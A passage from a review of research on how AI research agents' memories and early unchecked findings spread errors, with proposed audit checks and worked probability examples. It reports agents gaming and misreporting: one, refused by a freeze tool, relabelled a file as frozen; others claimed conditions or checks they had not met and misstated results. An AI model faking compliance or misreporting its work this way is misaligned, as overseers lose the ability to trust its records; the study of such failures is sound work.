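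Screening conclusions before the agent stored them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 vetted each new rule, an agent that kept only conclusions improved from 38.7% to 46.0% in WebShop, but adding the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Pruning had little success. AutoRefine, which deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of its established rules every two rounds, beat the plain store of conclusions in only two of the nine combinations. It also writes and retrieves rules differently, so the results may not be due to pruning.

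Anti-Persistence made only slightly fewer model calls than raw records, averaging 9.3 per task against 9.5, and it made more in five of the nine combinations. These counts don't account for the length of each call.

The method's lead in success rate may partly reflect tuning. In tests with Qwen in ALFWorld and WebShop, the researchers varied how quickly old outcomes lose weight and how many records and outcomes the agent looks up. The default settings did best every time. In WebShop, all eight alternatives scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, below the 50.7% that Qwen reached with raw records alone. In ALFWorld, the alternatives still beat raw records. A designer who adopts the method should expect to tune it, on different tasks from those used to judge it.

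### Does the evidence show reproduction?

Success rates don't show where new errors come from. To look for error reproduction, Wang and colleagues traced which stored rules were in the context when the agent produced each record, and which new rules came from those records. They flagged a rule as harmful if the agent succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it did not. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama in ALFWorld.

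This is an association, and other causes could produce it. If an agent retrieves certain rules mainly for hard tasks, both those rules and their descendants will look harmful. A rule could also be flagged after only three retrievals, so many flags could be due to chance. The paper gives no group sizes, and the totals were not rechecked against the detailed logs. A stronger test would extend the planted-note test by deleting the false note after the agent has acted on it, then comparing how often the same error returns with how often it occurs in runs that never contained the note.

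The design also depends on a clear success signal. In all three environments, the program checks whether the agent completed the task, and the agent uses the result to sort its records into successes and failures. A research agent rarely has such a signal. In the running example, the leaked test set gives method A a high score, so the agent would record the run as a success and draw new lessons from it each time. The false score would remain even if the agent discarded those lessons.

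### Raw records can spread errors too

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested agents that store past tasks with their own outputs and use them as examples. They found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output closely resembled the stored output. This helps if the stored output was right, but otherwise the agent tends to repeat the error, and storing the new output gives later tasks another bad example.

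The study used three agents, all running mainly on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about health records, AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. The researchers varied which outputs each agent kept in memory.

| What entered the memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
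| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything gave the worst result for all three agents. AgentDriver did worse even when it added only outputs that a model had approved than when it kept just its 180 initial examples. To measure how much the errors mattered, the researchers repeated the AgentDriver runs with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's outputs with the correct ones. The performance gap between the original and corrected runs widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on a model's approval. It closed when the agent stored only outputs close to the correct path.

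Deleting old records also requires a reliable way to judge results. The researchers removed records that had been used several times with poor results. When they judged results against the known answers, this raised the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, it lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the model misjudged outputs and removed useful examples.

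A research agent needs to keep raw records of its past runs so that someone can discover an error later. But if the agent treats those runs as models to follow, it can copy the error. It should therefore read old runs as evidence of what happened, and use them as examples only when something other than its own judgement has confirmed the result.

### How research agents accept and reject findings

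Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting it or undoing its effects. They warn that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence just because the agent retrieves it more readily. They ask, among other things, where a stored item came from, whether the agent can revise it, and whether anyone can reverse the decisions that relied on it.

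Some research agents now include ways of handling this. DeepScientist (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve on published machine-learning methods over weeks of experiments. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that turns a topic into hypotheses, experiments and a paper. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes AFS, a platform for projects that run for tens of hours, and reports no benchmark. *Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that searches for new mathematical records.

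| System | How a finding connects to its evidence | What gives it accepted status | What happens if it fails or proves false |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist | The system adds the logs and results of each experiment to the finding's record | A model's scores select an idea for testing. If it beats the baseline, the system promotes it and runs further experiments | The idea stays in memory with its results. The cycle has no step for demoting a promoted finding |
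| YouRA | A state file links hypotheses to their evidence and dates every change | The hypothesis passes its mandatory tests | The agent repairs the code, then redesigns the hypothesis or returns to the research question. A registry keeps failed hypotheses |
| AFS | A ledger lists the files, with digital fingerprints that the platform recomputes at the end | The evidence meets conditions that the agent froze before starting | The paper reports it as refuted, and dead ends go into a knowledge base |
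| Épi | Lessons refer to the code and outputs behind them | A fixed program confirms that the result is valid and the gain large enough | The program rejects the result. The agent keeps abandoned branches, with reasons |

A link to evidence is useful only if the agent can't fake it. In one AFS project, a tool rejected a request to freeze a file, so the agent saved the file again with a label saying it was frozen. In another case, an agent reported that it had met 11 of 12 conditions when none of its entries matched them. The platform's designers responded by having a program compute such totals from the ledger. The platform also won't start an experiment without a frozen plan, because agents under pressure had worked around instructions in the prompt. These measures protect the record from alteration, but none would reveal the leak in the running example, because a leaked test file still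 has a valid fingerprint.

Épi has the strictest rule for accepting a result, which its subject makes possible. Before the search begins, the researchers fix a reference value, a validity check and a minimum gain δ. If V is 1 for a valid result and 0 for an invalid one, and Δ is the improvement over the reference, the system accepts a result when

V = 1 and Δ ≥ δ.

In one task, the agent had to fit 34 regular pentagons into the smallest possible equilateral triangle. It started from a published arrangement in a triangle with sides of about 12.9814 and found one that fit in a triangle with sides of about 12.9756. Anyone can check the coordinates, so a later search can safely start from them. The agent's lessons about why a method worked can't be checked the same way. A different model reviews how the agent interprets its progress, but this protects less well against errors than the program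 that checks the results.

Beating a baseline is weaker evidence, because a system that tests many ideas will find some that win by luck. DeepScientist generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and counted 21 as innovations. Its follow-up experiments, which include tests on new datasets, should remove some of the ideas that won by luck, and three human experts checked the outputs and filtered out hallucinations. Method A would pass the baseline comparison because of its 3-point lead on the leaked test set, but it might fail on a new dataset. That is a good reason to require a test on new data before promotion.

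A system can also be wrong about what failed. YouRA treats refuted approaches as constraints on later work, and Épi stores dead ends. If method B lost only because of a bug, a note that "B does not work" would keep the agent from running B again, so no later result would contradict the note. A false dead end could therefore last longer than a false success, which leads to more experiments that could expose the error. Épi keeps the code of an abandoned branch along with the reason for abandoning it, which makes such a mistake easier to reverse.

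Little is known about how well these designs prevent false findings from persisting. Woo and colleagues compared YouRA with two other research agents on ten tasks, using three Claude models. Four judges rated the resulting papers from 1 to 10. YouRA averaged 4.20 with Sonnet 4.5, 4.45 with Opus 4.5 and 5.05 with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 3.62, 4.28 and 4.42 for the better of the other two agents. With Opus, its lead was only 0.17 points, while its scores had a standard deviation of 1.51 between tasks. Removing the state file lowered the scores, so persistent records seem to improve the papers. But a convincing paper can contain a false finding, so the ratings don't measure whether false findings persisted. Similarly, Épi's 120 records are results of the whole system and don't measure how much its memory contributed.

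### A note that someone can overturn

The evidence favours always keeping raw records and treating any stored conclusion as a pointer to them. In the running example, the agent could replace "method A beats method B by 3 points" with the note below, which uses invented scores.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Method A scored 84% and method B 81% on the current test set |
| Raw output | The evaluation logs of both runs, each with its command, exit code, code version and list of data files |
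| Number of runs | One for each method |
| Status | Provisional. May suggest experiments but may not rule any out |
| What would overturn it | Any overlap between the training and test files (not checked), or no lead for A when each method has five runs |
| Used in | No experiments so far |

The claim gives the measurement but not the general statement that A is better. A script should fill in the scores, number of runs and file paths, because a model writing them from memory may get them wrong. The status line keeps B in the comparison so that later logs include results for B as well as A.

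The note includes the number of runs so that the next session can judge how far to trust the lead. Suppose each method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. Two equally good methods would then differ by 3 points or more in about 29% of single-run comparisons, but in less than 2% of comparisons between averages of five runs. More runs would not expose the leak, so the note also lists the comparison of files, marked "not checked" because nobody has made it yet. Comparing the files takes little work next to running ten experiments.

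If the comparison finds an overlap, the agent should keep the note, change its status to "withdrawn" and add the reason. By then the note's last field may list ten experiments the agent planned because of it. The logs of those experiments also contain scores from the leaked test set, so the agent should mark them and leave them out of future summaries until it has rerun the experiments on clean data.

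## Judging research that an agent built on its own earlier findings

If the agent in the running example never compares its data files, its owner will receive a finished paper about method A, and someone will have to decide how much of it to believe. The paper's ten later experiments are real and their logs are accurate, but they all depend on one earlier comparison that nobody checked.

In a long research run, an early result can affect many later steps. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, recorded 800 runs in which an agent tried to turn a scientific question into a finished report. The average run took 92 steps, with about one tool call each, and some logs ran past 4 million characters. In a run of that length, a result the agent writes down at step 20 stays in its context for the remaining 72 steps, unless compaction shortens or drops it. Ding and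 colleagues describe DeepScientist's campaign as a month long, and in a project of that length an early result reaches later work mainly through stored notes.

### How often research agents build on unchecked results

Fei and colleagues made 100 tasks from published papers in seven fields. They told the agent what scientists already knew and what still puzzled them, but not what the paper had found. The agent then searched the literature, ran experiments, wrote a report and reviewed it. Eight set-ups attempted every task once: six models in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini in OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers sorted the failures into 45 patterns. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, had access to the code, logs and data and looked for these patterns in all 800 runs.

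None of the 45 patterns is simply "builds on an unchecked result". These come closest:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Let a small early error grow into a later failure | 23.8% |
| Accepted a tool's output or its own intermediate result without question | 39.4% |
| Kept to a dead-end approach instead of planning again | 20.2% |
| Reached the target through a bug, a data leak or luck | 43.8% |
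| Found a severe flaw in its own review and did not fix it | 82.5% |

In one run of the first kind, the agent was measuring the error of weather forecasts and fixed only half of a bug in its formula. It divided by 121, the number of latitudes, instead of 240, the number of longitudes. This made every error too large by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41, and the agent reported 37.9 metres instead of about 26.9. The bug inflated all the figures equally, so comparisons between forecasts were unaffected and gave the agent no reason to suspect it during review. In a run of the second kind, a tenfold unit error made one type of battery wear look impossible to detect. A published paper had detected it, but the agent reported its own result as a critical finding against that paper.

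The agent did not plan new experiments around the false result in either case. The 23.8% covers any early mistake that spoiled the outcome, so it is not a rate of snowballing.

The 82.5% is closer to commitment, because the agent had stated the flaw itself. One agent reported that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4% at predicting a building's heating and cooling load. In its own review, the agent called this headline result "uninterpretable" because the neural network had barely learned anything, but the abstract still opened with the 22.4%. The system's design could also explain this, since the review was the last stage of a run with a fixed budget and nothing forced the agent to change the report. Fei and colleagues suggest that a system could reject the report until either the result or the claim changes, but they did not test this.

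The percentages are probably too high. The judge was told to find 25 to 40 issues in each run, and a program normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28, after which the judge had to list at least five more. The judge also had to record a failure when an agent named a flaw but did not correct it, so the failures may include weaknesses that an agent openly disclosed but could no longer fix. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for individual patterns, and they are less confident in those that require judging the agent's reasoning, which include the second, third and fifth rows of the table.

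They also attribute the fault to the models rather than the surrounding software, because the same patterns recur in all eight set-ups. But no model ran in more than one of the three programs, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the model from those of the software.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, measured something closer to snowballing. They studied six agents that search the web and write up what they find: Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce. They define *hallucination propagation* as a planned action that looks reasonable in itself but builds on an earlier hallucinated claim. Such actions made up between 0.2% (Perplexity) and 1.8% (Qwen) of all planned actions. They give no figure for Grok because it does not show its plans.

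These rates are low, even though the 100 questions were chosen to provoke hallucinations. Between 10% and 15% of the agents' claims had no support in anything they had retrieved, but few later actions were based on such claims. The rates are per action, though, so at 1%, an agent that plans 100 actions will on average base one of them on something false. A mistake early in a project can matter more than its share of the actions suggests.

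Zhan and colleagues also linked errors into chains and found that more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run for Gemini and OpenAI. They conclude that early errors are especially dangerous. The result is partly due to timing, because an early error has more of the run left in which another can follow it. If errors fell evenly across a run and any later one could follow from any earlier one, 5/9 of the source errors, or about 56%, would fall in the first third. The links are also inferred. A program connected two claims when the first implied the second, even if the agent could have taken both from the same misleading page.

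Neither study measures what happens after a false finding has steered a project for weeks. Ding and colleagues looked at two representative discovery systems, DeepScientist and EvoScientist. EvoScientist keeps separate memories for ideas and experiments and records failed directions in both, but neither system measures how well it recovers when a finding it has promoted proves false. This gap is common, and of the 435 works in the survey, Ding and colleagues count only 27 that deal with rolling back an agent's state.

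The evidence on snowballing in research is therefore thin, and much of what this reference has described comes from other settings.

| Finding | Where researchers measured it | Does it measure snowballing in research? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents keep conclusions that their own reviews undermine | Full research runs | Partly. It shows persistence, not new work built on the error |
| Later actions build on hallucinated claims | Web research | Yes, for searching and summarising. There were no experiments |
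| Models reject claims they made to defend an answer | Primes, senators and flights | No, carried over |
| Models correct a user's error more readily than their own | Simple questions and mathematics problems | No, carried over |
| A false value in memory changes later answers | Questions about long conversations | No, carried over |
| Rules descended from harmful rules are more often harmful | Simulated households, shopping and elementary science | No, carried over |

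The carried-over results show that the mechanisms exist, but a judge should not use their percentages to estimate how much of an agent's paper is wrong. Neither Fei et al. nor Zhan et al. gave an agent's false finding to the same model in a fresh session, so we can't tell from their data how many of these errors the model could have recognised.

### Counting one result several times

Even a true result can mislead an agent that reads it too often. Suppose that before any experiment the odds that method A is better than method B are 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%. The first comparison favours A. Such a result is three times as likely if A really is better as it is if A is not, so its *likelihood ratio* is 3. The rule for updating is

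new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1.5, or 60%, that A is better, then runs a comparison whose result is three times as likely if A is better than if it isn't. The odds become 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, or 82%. The agent saves a note of the result, rereads it during the next two planning sessions, and each time counts it as new evidence of the same strength. The odds become 4.5 × 3 × 3 = 40.5, or 98%, although the agent has learned nothing since the comparison. Rereading the note should have a likelihood ratio of 1, because once the result is known, the note's contents are the same whether or not A is better.

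An agent can make this mistake without doing any arithmetic, for example by writing a summary that calls a finding "consistently supported" because it appears in three earlier summaries. A team of agents can make it too. If a lead agent sends the note to four helpers and each returns a plan that assumes A is better, the lead has five texts but still only one result. Messages between agents are also easy to overlook when a finding has to be deleted. Ding and colleagues, discussing medical agents, list them with summaries and cached prompts among the places that a deletion has to reach.

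Zhan and colleagues found that repetition may sway agents when they read web pages. They grouped the retrieved passages by meaning and looked at the most relevant quarter of the groups in each run. The agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones, and all six systems ignored small groups more often. However, a group counted as used if the agent used any passage in it, so large groups were more likely to count as used simply because they had more passages. The study also looked at web pages, not the agent's own notes.

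New experiments count for more than rereading, but not without limit if they share a flaw. Let ℓ be the probability that the test set has leaked into the training data. Assume that a leaked test set favours A whichever method is better, and does so as often as a clean one would if A really were better. Then n new comparisons on that test set, all favouring A, multiply the odds by

1 ÷ (ℓ + (1 − ℓ)/3ⁿ).

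If ℓ is 10%, one comparison multiplies the odds by 2.5 and brings A to 79%. Ten comparisons multiply them by almost 10 and bring A to 94%. More comparisons on the same data can't raise the multiplier above 1/ℓ, which is 10. The agent that only reread its note was already at 98%. To justify that figure, it has to lower ℓ, which it can do in a few minutes by comparing the two lists of files.

### Five checks on an agent's conclusions

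For each main conclusion in an agent's paper, a judge can:

1. trace it to a raw output;
2. put it to a fresh session that has none of the agent's notes;
3. rerun the earliest result on which most of the others depend;
4. compare runs of the project with and without the notes;
5. list what someone must redo if a finding falls.

The first two take minutes to hours for each conclusion. The third takes as long as the original experiment, and the fourth can take many times the resources of the whole project. The fifth is quick if the agent recorded what each finding was used for and slow if someone has to reconstruct it.

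### Tracing a conclusion to its raw output

The judge starts with a sentence in the paper, finds the file it came from, and checks whether the two agree. According to Fei and colleagues, the evidence of most of the failures they saw was already in the agent's folder. In one run, the agent reported that removing half the connections in a small neural network cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The results file listed 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after. The agent had halved the figure in its write-up without computing the new one.

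Reading only the paper is a poor substitute for checking the agent's files. One agent reported cataloguing 44 passages from historical texts as a check, but its code contained no such catalogue. An automatic grader still gave the work full marks. Fei and colleagues compared their judge, which could read the files, with a single call to the same model that saw only the transcript. The judge found 81% of the failures that experts had marked, against 64% for the single call, and fewer of its findings were false alarms. Some of the gain may come from the judge's detailed instructions and longer working time.

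A judge who knows the field can often spot an implausible number without running any code. In one of the runs, an agent reported that a protein and a strand of DNA had a contact area of 47 square ångströms, when more than 1,000 would be normal.

A correctly reported number can still be a bad measurement, as the leaked test set shows, so the trace has to continue from the output to the data files, the code version and the number of runs. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports tests in which auditing agents looked for corrupted claims in the records of several research systems. The auditors missed inflated performance figures and misreported warnings about corrupted data when the records were poorly organised. It adds that such tests measure whether an auditor can find errors in a record, not whether the science is right.

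Sometimes the records needed to trace a finding are not public. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey by the same group, examined the public record of 24 systems that carry out research. Of these, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. Without logs, a judge can rerun the code but cannot tell whether it ever produced the published number.

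Fei and colleagues allowed their AI judge 90 minutes for a full audit of each run, and up to three and a half hours when it had to repeat calculations. About one in seven of the failures it reported did not match the experts' labels, so a person still has to confirm the serious ones.

### Asking a fresh session

The second check looks for conclusions that seem convincing only to an agent that has been working from them. The judge opens a fresh session, supplies the raw output and the list of inputs, and asks what they show about A and B. It is better to leave out the agent's conclusion, since the model might simply agree with it. The judge can then put the agent's exact claim to another fresh session, along with a matching true claim, as in the separate-session test.

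The session must not be able to open the agent's notes or the draft paper. Fei and colleagues gave their judge a similar rule. If an agent had read the original paper before starting work, its agreement with the paper did not count as an independent finding.

If the fresh session rejects the conclusion, the judge has good reason to look further, but the judge learns less if it accepts, because the same model may make the same mistake again. Tan and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can repeat one wrong answer across fresh samples. Zhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in research agents, which rarely succeeded on a second run at a question they had failed on the first. Each agent answered 50 questions in two separate runs, and its outcomes differed between runs on at most 3 of them. The most accurate agent still failed 30 questions in both runs. Every agent failed both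 times on at least nine in ten of the questions it failed at all. The researchers had chosen hard questions, however, and an agent's two wrong answers to a question may have differed.

Asking more fresh sessions helps only with errors that vary from one session to the next. Let s be the chance that the model always misses a particular flaw, and let m be the chance that a session misses it otherwise. The chance that n sessions all miss it is

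s + (1 − s)mⁿ.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a blind spot that makes every session miss a flaw, and that without the blind spot each session independently misses it 40% of the time. One session then misses the flaw 58% of the time, three sessions all miss it 34% of the time, and ten all miss it 30% of the time. Since sessions after the third help little, the judge should instead try a different model, which may not share the blind spot, or better still, check the finding against a calculation or a source.

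### Choosing what to rerun

Rerunning everything would cost as much as the original project. A judge with limited time can rank the early findings by how much depends on them. If d later results depend on a finding, p is the chance that it is wrong, and c is the cost of rerunning it, then

d × p ÷ c

is the number of later results that an hour of rerunning can be expected to save from a false start. Suppose ten results depend on the comparison of A and B, the judge puts the chance of a mistake at 20%, and a clean rerun takes two hours. The score is 1. A finding about the learning rate that supports three results, with the same chance of a mistake and a one-hour rerun, scores 0.6 and comes second. The probabilities are guesses, but the ranking usually depends more on d, which the judge can count.

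*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), a study of biomedical research agents, proposes that an agent with a fixed budget should decide for itself which calculations to repeat, which parts of its state to restore and which new measurements to take. The study does not test how well agents would make these decisions.

A rerun has to change whatever might be wrong. The faulty weather formula will return 37.9 metres every time, so the judge needs new code to check it. Repeating the comparison on the leaked test set will favour A again, so that check needs new data. Automatic reruns inside a research system often lack this independence. Nine of the systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* ran experiments in a closed loop without people. Seven of them only repeated runs mechanically, and one claimed a validation that nobody outside had checked. The ninth had outside validation, but it predates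 language-model agents.

### Running the project without the notes

To find out whether a conclusion depends on the notes, the judge reruns the project with the same model, data, tools and budget but an empty memory. Several runs with the notes and several without are better than one of each. If both groups reach the conclusion, the notes did not cause it, although a flaw in the shared data still could have. If only the runs with notes reach it, the notes contain either a real discovery that is hard to make twice or an error, so the judge checks the raw output behind them. The planted-note test only checks whether the agent would follow a note that the judge knows to be false.

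*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes a stricter version for deciding whether a claimed discovery counts as one. A fresh agent uses the same model and gets the same starting material and every web page the original agent saw, with one specified item removed. It may reason and test its code, but it gets no new scores or measurements. It counts as recovering the result if its method is valid and its score is at least x − ε, where x is the original score and ε is a small tolerance that the testers fix in advance.

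If n fresh agents all fail to recover the result, the chance that one more would succeed is below

1 − α^(1/n)

with confidence 1 − α. At 95% confidence, ten failures show only that the chance is below 26%, and it takes 29 to bring it below 10%. For a project that takes an agent eight hours, 29 runs use 232 hours of computing. Most judges will not pay for that, and a cheaper alternative is to repeat one decision instead of the whole project. The agent can start from the point where it chose between A and B, once with the notes and once without, and stop as soon as it has chosen.

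The judge should compare the evidence as well as the verdicts. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* tested agents that check scientific claims and found that an agent's verdict did not always reflect its path through the evidence. A run with the notes and a run without them may both favour A, but if the first relies on the old note and the second on a new experiment with clean data, only the second gives a reason to believe A.

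### Listing what falls with a finding

If the comparison of A and B turns out to be wrong, some of the paper's other results are false, some are unsupported and some are unaffected. The judge sorts them by whether and how each one depends on the comparison.

| How the later work used "A beats B" | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats the claim | The paper's headline | Withdraw it until there is a clean comparison |
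| It used the same flawed data | Ten experiments scored on the leaked test set | Rerun them on clean data |
| It followed from the choice of A | The decision never to tune method B | Tune B and compare again |
| It does not depend on the claim | Measurements of how long each training run took | Keep it |

The third row is the easiest to miss, because an experiment that the agent never ran leaves no log. Rerunning the ten experiments would not reveal it either, since all ten could come out well on clean data even if B would have done better given the same attention.

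Ordinary memory systems help little in drawing up this list. Ding and colleagues tried five of them with a small language model, in a pilot that included events such as deletions, conflicting instructions and actions that had to be undone. The three that stored the full text of events met 7 of 15 obligations, and the two that extracted short facts met 3 and 4. The text stores could usually show that something had been deleted, but had no place to record which actions someone had reversed. The researchers present these results to illustrate missing fields, not to rank products.

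Another way to recover is to restore a state saved before the error and continue from it. *DiscoveryAgent* describes doing this after a problem with access to test data affected one campaign. The developers restored the state saved at the end of round 5, resumed at round 6 with stronger restrictions, and audited the later rounds to confirm that no further access had occurred. Restoring a saved state spares the judge from tracing every dependency, but it also discards whatever the abandoned rounds got right. It works only if someone saved the state and can establish when the error entered. In the running example the error entered with the first comparison, so the agent would have to start almost from the beginning.
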